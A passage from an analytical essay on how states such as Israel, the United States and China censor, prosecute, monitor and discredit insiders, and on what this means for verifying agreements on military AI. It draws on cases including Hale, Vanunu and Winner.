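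The ruling came almost 17 years after the press conference, so an officer deciding whether to speak could not have relied on it. The court also has no authority over the United States, China or Israel. For insiders in those countries, the most useful clause in an agreement would require each state to name the verifier in its secrecy and whistleblower laws as a lawful recipient of limited facts. An officer would then commit no crime by reporting that a unit had skipped its reviews.

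## How states prevent and punish disclosures

Governments may stop insiders from reporting to a verifier because they want to protect methods and operations, keep soldiers and officials out of court, or sometimes hide a broken promise. Outsiders usually see only the secrecy, which looks much the same whatever the reason.

### Why an honest state keeps secrets

Some disclosures help an enemy directly. During the 2026 war with Iran, the Israeli military forbade reporters to publish exactly where Iranian missiles had landed. The chief censor, Colonel Netanel Kula, said the aim was "to prevent assistance to the enemy during wartime" (Ziv, *How Israel is censoring damage reporting about the war on Iran*). This is a good reason, because a missile crew that learns it missed by 800 metres can correct its aim.

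An army that uses targeting software also has a reason to hide the clues the software relies on and the rating at which it flags someone, even if the army carefully reviews every name. If militants learned that changing phones often raised their rating, they could keep the same phone. The software would then miss more of them, and civilians would make up a larger share of the people it flagged.

Disclosures can also endanger individuals. In 2003 officials in George W. Bush's administration revealed a CIA operative's identity to reporters, and prosecutors later demanded that the reporters name their sources. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reporter’s Privilege and Government Employee Confidential Sources* (2026), one of the three appeal court judges was willing to protect reporters' sources in some leak cases, but not in this one, partly because of the risk to CIA operatives.

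Avoiding legal liability can be one of several motives for restricting disclosures. +972 Magazine's *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship* reports that Israel severely restricts publication of the names of soldiers suspected of war crimes. This can protect the soldiers from revenge attacks, but it also makes foreign prosecutors' work harder.

### What a punishment reveals

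Honest and cheating states both have secrets, so a prosecution is weak evidence of whether a state broke its commitment. Suppose a government would prosecute someone who leaked real targeting records in 80% of cases if it was keeping its commitment and in 90% if it was not. A prosecution would then raise a verifier's estimate of the probability of a violation from 20% to only 22%.

A charge of revealing defence secrets is good evidence that the leaked records are real, because a government has little reason to bring that charge against someone who made them up.

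A political motive for a prosecution does not show that the defendant is innocent. On 4 December 2026 an American judge sentenced John Bolton, a former national security adviser who had become a harsh critic of Donald Trump, to six months in prison for unlawfully retaining classified information. Bolton had shared diary notes with his wife and daughter while he prepared his memoirs, according to Xinhua's *Sentencian a seis meses de cárcel a exasesor de Seguridad Nacional* (2026). Trump welcomed the sentence, but Bolton had told the judge that he broke the law.

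### Israel's military censor

Israeli editors must submit articles on security matters to the military censor, a unit of military intelligence, before publishing them. The censor may intervene only if an article is almost certain to cause real harm to state security, as +972 Magazine's *15 articles par jour* explains. But the censor's list of security subjects includes intelligence activities and undisclosed arms contracts, which would cover many disclosures about military AI.

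| | Average year, 2011–2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items submitted | Just under 12,000 | 20,770 | 17,176 |
| Banned entirely | About 320 | 1,635 | 753 |
| Partly cut | About 2,300 | 6,265 | 4,974 |
| Share banned or cut | About 22% | 38% | 33% |

Wars produce more articles about troops and missiles, so the increase does not prove that the censor applied a stricter standard. The figures also leave out stories that editors never submitted. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, said his newsroom did not even investigate many subjects because it expected the censor to stop the story (GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*). If every editor dropped the stories they expected the censor to block, the censor's intervention rate would fall even though readers were learning less.

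The censor can delay evidence as well as suppress it. Rapoport cited a report that the army was using bunker-busting bombs that released lethal gas in Hamas's tunnels. The censor caused "a lot of problems" when Rapoport's outlet first published the report in January 2024, but allowed a much more detailed version after the Israeli media began to discuss hostages who had suffocated in the tunnels.

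Israeli editors are not allowed to tell readers that the censor has changed an article. In August 2025 the news site Walla reported that the prime minister's office at military headquarters in Tel Aviv was unusable and needed renovation, but did not say what had damaged it. Columbia Journalism Review treats this as a case where an observer can guess that the censor intervened. Gaps are usually harder to spot. +972 Magazine must also submit its security stories to the censor, so readers cannot tell whether the censor removed anything from its report on Lavender. The officers may have mentioned details that the article omits. The censor's approval does not confirm that an article is accurate, because the censor's job is to stop harmful stories, whether or not they are true.

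The restrictions are applied unevenly. The Intercept (2023) obtained a censorship order that listed eight forbidden subjects, including the weapons the army was using. A cautious editor might have taken that to include targeting software, even though the army was publicly boasting about its own, the Gospel. +972 Magazine reports that the nationalist Channel 14 repeatedly published sensitive battle plans in 2025 without penalty, while Kula reportedly removed articles about a home abroad that Benjamin Netanyahu's son had bought.

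Israeli journalists often get round the censor by publishing in foreign media. The previous chief censor asked the attorney general to investigate reporters who did this, but the attorney general refused. Israel also deported or refused entry to at least ten foreign journalists in October 2026, compared with six in the previous nine months, according to *Israeli restrictions on foreign press surged during election month* (Durgham, Othman and Massalha, 2026). An Israeli insider whose story the censor might block at home therefore has fewer foreign reporters to meet.

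### The Espionage Act

The United States has no comparable censor and relies more on punishing people after they disclose information, mainly under the Espionage Act of 1917. The Act makes it a crime to keep or pass on defence information without permission. Prosecutors charged Edward Snowden under it, and The Washington Times (2021) notes that he left for Russia two days after they unsealed the charges. The files he copied led to official inquiries, but he could not use that as a defence. Thoelecke (2026), in *The Public Interest Defense*, explains that motive is irrelevant under the Act, so it barely distinguishes a spy from a whistleblower.

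Daniel Hale's case is closer to the use of AI in targeting. Hale was an Air Force intelligence analyst and later a contractor at the agency that analyses satellite imagery. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Intelligence Analyst Sentenced to 45 Months in Prison*, he printed 36 documents from his top secret computer, including 23 unrelated to his job, and gave at least 17 to a reporter.

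Knight Institute's *United States v. Hale* (2021) describes leaked documents that showed how the government chose people to kill with drones away from conventional battlefields. One set out a rule giving the military 60 days to strike a target after the president approved it. Another indicated that during five months of an operation in Afghanistan, nearly 90% of the people killed were not the intended targets. The documents are stronger evidence for both points than an insider's testimony would likely have been.

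Hale pleaded guilty under the Espionage Act in 2021. The judge told him that he could have drawn the same attention to the killing of innocent people "without leaking any of these documents, frankly". That is doubtful, because without documents officials could have dismissed his claims as one former analyst's opinion. The Act also covers secrets passed on by word of mouth, so to stay within the law he would have had to leave out the details that made his claims checkable.

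The judge also said he wanted a substantial sentence to deter people whom Hale might inspire, according to the Courage Foundation, which campaigned for Hale. The 45-month sentence was, at the time, the fourth-longest in an Espionage Act leak case (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Daniel Hale sentenced to 45 months in leak prosecution*).

Thoelecke wants Congress to add a narrow public-interest defence for people who expose government wrongdoing responsibly. Governments can object that this would let every employee with a clearance decide what to reveal, and that prosecutors might have to disclose more secrets to prove the harm. Canada's secrecy law allows such a defence for some intelligence staff but, to limit the first problem, usually requires them to have gone to official bodies first.

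H.R. 7930, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in March 2026, would require prosecutors to prove that the accused specifically intended to injure the United States or aid a foreign power, according to GovInfo's *Classified Information*. This would probably have helped Hale. It might not help an officer who reported to a verifier that included Chinese officials, because a prosecutor could call that aiding a foreign power.

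The Act deters disclosures by people who have documents and want to stay in the country. Officials who leak to support the government's position have less to fear. Chip Gibbons, an activist, said after the sentencing that Hale would not be in prison if his documents had supported American military action. Nobody can test that claim, but the officials who briefed reporters against Anthropic in 2026 were advancing their administration's argument. If prosecutors pursue critics more often than allies, the leaks that reach the public will make the government look better than the full record would.

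### Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, where he secretly took dozens of photographs. In 1986 he brought them to the Sunday Times of London. The newspaper had published forged Hitler diaries three years earlier, so its editors sent a reporter to Israel to check Vanunu's background and had experts assess his claims. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned him for two days, and Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, studied his material. Both found the evidence convincing.

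Vanunu described a plant that separated about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs at roughly four kilograms each. The newspaper concluded that Israel might have as many as 200. His photographs are strong evidence that the plant existed, but the number of weapons is less certain because it depends on how long the plant had run at that rate. Researchers now commonly estimate about 90 warheads.

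The newspaper spent weeks checking Vanunu's story, which made it more believable but also gave Israel time to catch him. Before publishing, it also took some of the material to the Israeli embassy for comment. While he waited, Vanunu met a woman who called herself Cindy and worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. She persuaded him to fly to Rome, where agents drugged him on 30 September and took him to Israel by sea. The article appeared five days later.

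Israeli agents seized Vanunu in Rome, which he revealed by writing it on his palm and holding his hand against the window of a police van. An Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners without permission.

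Mossad's kidnapping of Mordechai Vanunu made it harder to dismiss him as a fantasist, since the agency would hardly have gone to such trouble over a hoaxer. But it also prevented experts from asking him about the weak points in his account. British intelligence, by contrast, could question the Soviet defector Vladimir Pasechnik for years. No other worker from Dimona appears to have made a comparable disclosure since, but that would be expected whether or not there was more to tell.

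### Secrecy and families in China

China's secrecy laws are broad enough to cover information that other countries would publish. The revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could have adverse effects if leaked. People with access to state secrets need permission to travel abroad, and restrictions on travel and new jobs continue for a time after they leave their posts. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", without defining those interests precisely.

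The penalties can be extreme. In 2016 Chinese state television reported that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a computer technician at a research institute, to death for selling about 150,000 classified documents to a foreign power. Outsiders had no open trial or independent reporting to rely on, so they could not tell whether he was the spy the government described or a whistleblower.

Broad laws also affect evidence that no insider leaked. In 2023 Chinese data companies restricted foreign access to some corporate and academic databases. Researchers have used similar public records to trace police purchases in Xinjiang. If such records disappear, verifiers will depend more on insiders when insiders face greater danger.

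States can put pressure on people they cannot arrest through their relatives. Gulchehra Hoja, a Uyghur journalist in the United States, reported on the Xinjiang camps for Radio Free Asia. In early 2018, Chinese authorities detained about two dozen of her relatives. Asiye Abdulahad, who lived in the Netherlands, helped pass on the China Cables. She and her former husband said that Chinese security officers had met him in Dubai and tried to recruit him to spy on her.

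This pressure affects who speaks as well as how many people do. Someone with parents and children in Xinjiang has the most to lose. Exiles whose relatives have already left or are in prison can speak more freely, but many of these exiles left years ago, so their testimony may describe an older system than the one police now use.

### Administrators, logs and AI monitoring

Compartmentation reduces what any one insider can reveal, but it works poorly against the people who maintain the computers, as Snowden did. In 2013, after he left, the NSA's director said the agency planned to replace about 90% of its reported 1,000 system administrators with automation.

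Administrators can often open files from many programmes without taking part in any of them. If they are the main leakers, there will be many authentic documents and few people who can explain them. That makes mistakes like those over PRISM and SKYNET more likely. An officer who could say whether colleagues followed the written procedure may never have had access to a copy of it.

Agencies also record who opens and prints secret files. After the soldier Chelsea Manning leaked large numbers of documents, a 2011 presidential order required American agencies to set up programmes against such "insider threats". In 2017 The Intercept showed the government a leaked NSA report to authenticate it, and this check helped to expose the source, as a similar check had with Vanunu. Creases suggested that someone had printed the report, and the NSA found that six people had done so. One of them, Reality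 Winner, had emailed the news site from her work computer. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

FBI agents suspected Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor and systems administrator, of leaking classified information. They said they had found five occasions on which he opened classified information that later appeared in Washington Post articles (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026)). Using an intermediary does not necessarily protect a leaker from arrest. In October 2026 the FBI arrested another contractor, whom it accused of leaking to a person who repeatedly posted classified information to an online publication (Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026)).

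AI can extend an agency's monitoring of its staff by learning each employee's usual behaviour and flagging departures from it. Suppose an agency has 100,000 employees, 20 of whom plan to leak. If its software flags half of the 20 and 1% of everyone else, it will produce 10 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. The agency can still find this useful, because it can quietly inspect a thousand people's logs. But the people wrongly flagged may include analysts gathering evidence for a lawful complaint, since they also open files they do not normally need.

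People can avoid the logs by relying on memory or handwriting. Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, copied secrets by hand, according to the FBI. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to passing defence information to a foreign government (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*). Laatsch was trying to help another state, but a whistleblower could use the same method. Handwritten notes are much harder to authenticate than printed files, so better monitoring will probably shift the evidence from documents towards testimony.

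### Searches and secret orders against reporters

A government that cannot identify a source inside an agency may try to find one through a reporter's records. In April 2025, US Attorney General Pam Bondi reversed rules that had protected journalists in leak investigations, though she said the government would demand their records or testimony only as a last resort. On 14 January 2026, FBI agents investigating Perez-Lugones searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter. They took her phone, two laptops, a recorder, a hard drive and a watch, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter’s home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026). Bondi said publishing leaked secrets put national security and service members at grave risk.

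Natanson told the court that she had over 1,200 confidential sources in more than 120 agencies and their branches, and that they feared retribution. The warrant concerned one of them. The court recognised the government's strong interest in protecting secrets, but noted that perhaps only a handful of the more than a thousand seized documents were relevant. In May it confirmed that a judge, rather than a government team, would search the devices. This gave the other sources some protection, but they had already learned that the FBI could take a reporter's phone.

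Prosecutors have also tried to make reporters testify. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Justice Department summoned several journalists before grand juries in 2025 and 2026, then withdrew the demands in June and July 2026 after their employers challenged them. No federal appeals court appears to let reporters refuse to name a source to a grand jury unless the government is acting in bad faith. The withdrawals protected those journalists but did not establish a legal right to refuse.

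Other searches are secret. In one leak investigation, prosecutors asked the networking site LinkedIn for 18 months of records showing whom journalists had exchanged messages with, but not what they said. A judge forbade the company to tell the journalists, who might never have learned of the order if LinkedIn had complied. LinkedIn objected, and on 10 November 2026 an appeals court ordered much tighter limits (Yemi, *Reagan judge delivers stinging rebuke over Trump DOJ’s secret records grab*). The court wrote that a wish to avoid embarrassment does not give a government "the right to silence" (Tameez, 2026, *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists’ records*).

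The sources most likely to stop talking are those who have never leaked a secret but would lose their jobs for speaking. They often know whether staff follow a rule in practice, and the rule may not be classified. Journalists could also face charges under the Espionage Act. Just Security argued in October 2025 that restraint by presidents and prosecutors, more than the law's wording, had kept the government from using it against them.

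### Altered documents and planted forgeries

A state that cannot stop a disclosure can try to make people doubt it. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, compared documents that hackers had stolen from the journalist David Satter with the versions the hackers published. Someone had altered a report so that it appeared to show foreign funding for a wide range of Russian journalists and activists. The false passages were convincing partly because most of the document was real. Citizen Lab found links to earlier Russian-aligned operations but could not prove who was responsible.

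A state could discredit a genuine leak by slipping an obvious forgery into a collection of real targeting files, then exposing the forgery and inviting readers to reject everything else. It could also use up a verifier's time with a flood of separate forgeries. If a verifier receives eight genuine documents and 92 forgeries, has the staff to examine only 20, and cannot tell them apart beforehand, it will on average reach fewer than two of the genuine ones. Language models make such forgeries much easier to write, though not necessarily harder to disprove when they contain checkable dates and names.

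Official publicity can have a similar effect without forgery. An Israeli woman named Gili told +972 Magazine for *Inside the Israeli army's propaganda wing* that she believed "no one" about the war with Iran, neither the army's spokesperson nor military correspondents. People who distrust every source may ignore a true report as readily as a false one. This hurts anonymous witnesses most, because they cannot cite a name or career to show that they are genuine.

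### Open states look worse

All these methods make the number of disclosures a poor guide to the number of violations. Suppose an open state breaks a commitment twice, and each violation has a 50% chance of becoming public. A closed state breaks it 20 times, but each violation has only a 2% chance. On average, the public will learn of one violation by the open state and 0.4 by the closed one. The chance that it will learn of none of the closed state's violations is 67%.

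A verifier could correct for this if it knew the chance of exposure. If the chance were 2%, an average of 0.4 would imply 20 violations, since 0.4 divided by 2% is 20. But for a secretive state, the verifier might know only that the chance is between 0.2% and 5%, so the same average could mean anywhere from eight violations to 200.

The record of repression is also biased toward countries where information about it becomes public. Outsiders can count the Israeli censor's interventions because an Israeli magazine requests the figures each year and the censor supplies some of them. American judges published their criticism of the search of Natanson's home. No comparable count exists for China, where there may be fewer documented cases of interference with the press because the interference works.

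Open states could therefore reasonably fear an agreement that penalized violations whenever insiders revealed them, because it would punish them more than closed rivals for the same conduct. It would also give them a reason to become more secretive. A verifier could reduce this unfairness by not treating a lack of disclosures from a closed state as evidence of compliance, and by demanding more inspections or records where insiders cannot speak.

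### What an agreement could forbid

Every intelligence service needs compartmentation and security logs, so an agreement could not sensibly ban them. It could ban some uses of them, along with several of the other practices. Some breaches would be much easier to notice than others.

| Practice | Possible ban | Would a breach be visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Stopping editors from saying that an article was cut | Usually, because editors would know and the rule is public |
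| Prosecution | Charging someone for giving agreed facts to the verifier | Often in open courts, but a state could use another charge |
| Abduction | Seizing an informant abroad | Sometimes, if the host country investigates |
| Pressure on relatives | Punishing them for a disclosure | Relatives abroad may notice an arrest but cannot prove the reason |
| Staff monitoring | Using logs to identify people who reported | Rarely, because the state controls the logs |
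| Action against reporters | Searching for the source of a report on compliance | A raid is visible, but a secret order may not be |
| Forgeries | Planting false evidence | A forgery may be detectable, but its author often is not |

The ban on hiding censors' cuts would be the easiest for states to accept, because a newspaper could print a line saying that the censor had removed a passage about AI without revealing the secret. Verifiers would know where evidence was missing, but they would not learn about stories that editors never tried to publish.

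Retaliation against people who report through the verifier's own channel would be harder to see, but unlike outsiders, the verifier would know who had reported. Suppose 5% of a unit's staff normally leave each year, and ten people in the unit have reported problems. If four of the ten left within a year, the chance of this happening by coincidence would be about one in a thousand, so the verifier would have good reason to suspect that the state had identified them.

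It could not complain about those four people by name without confirming that they were informants, so it would have to ask the state to explain every departure from the unit, including those of people who had reported nothing.
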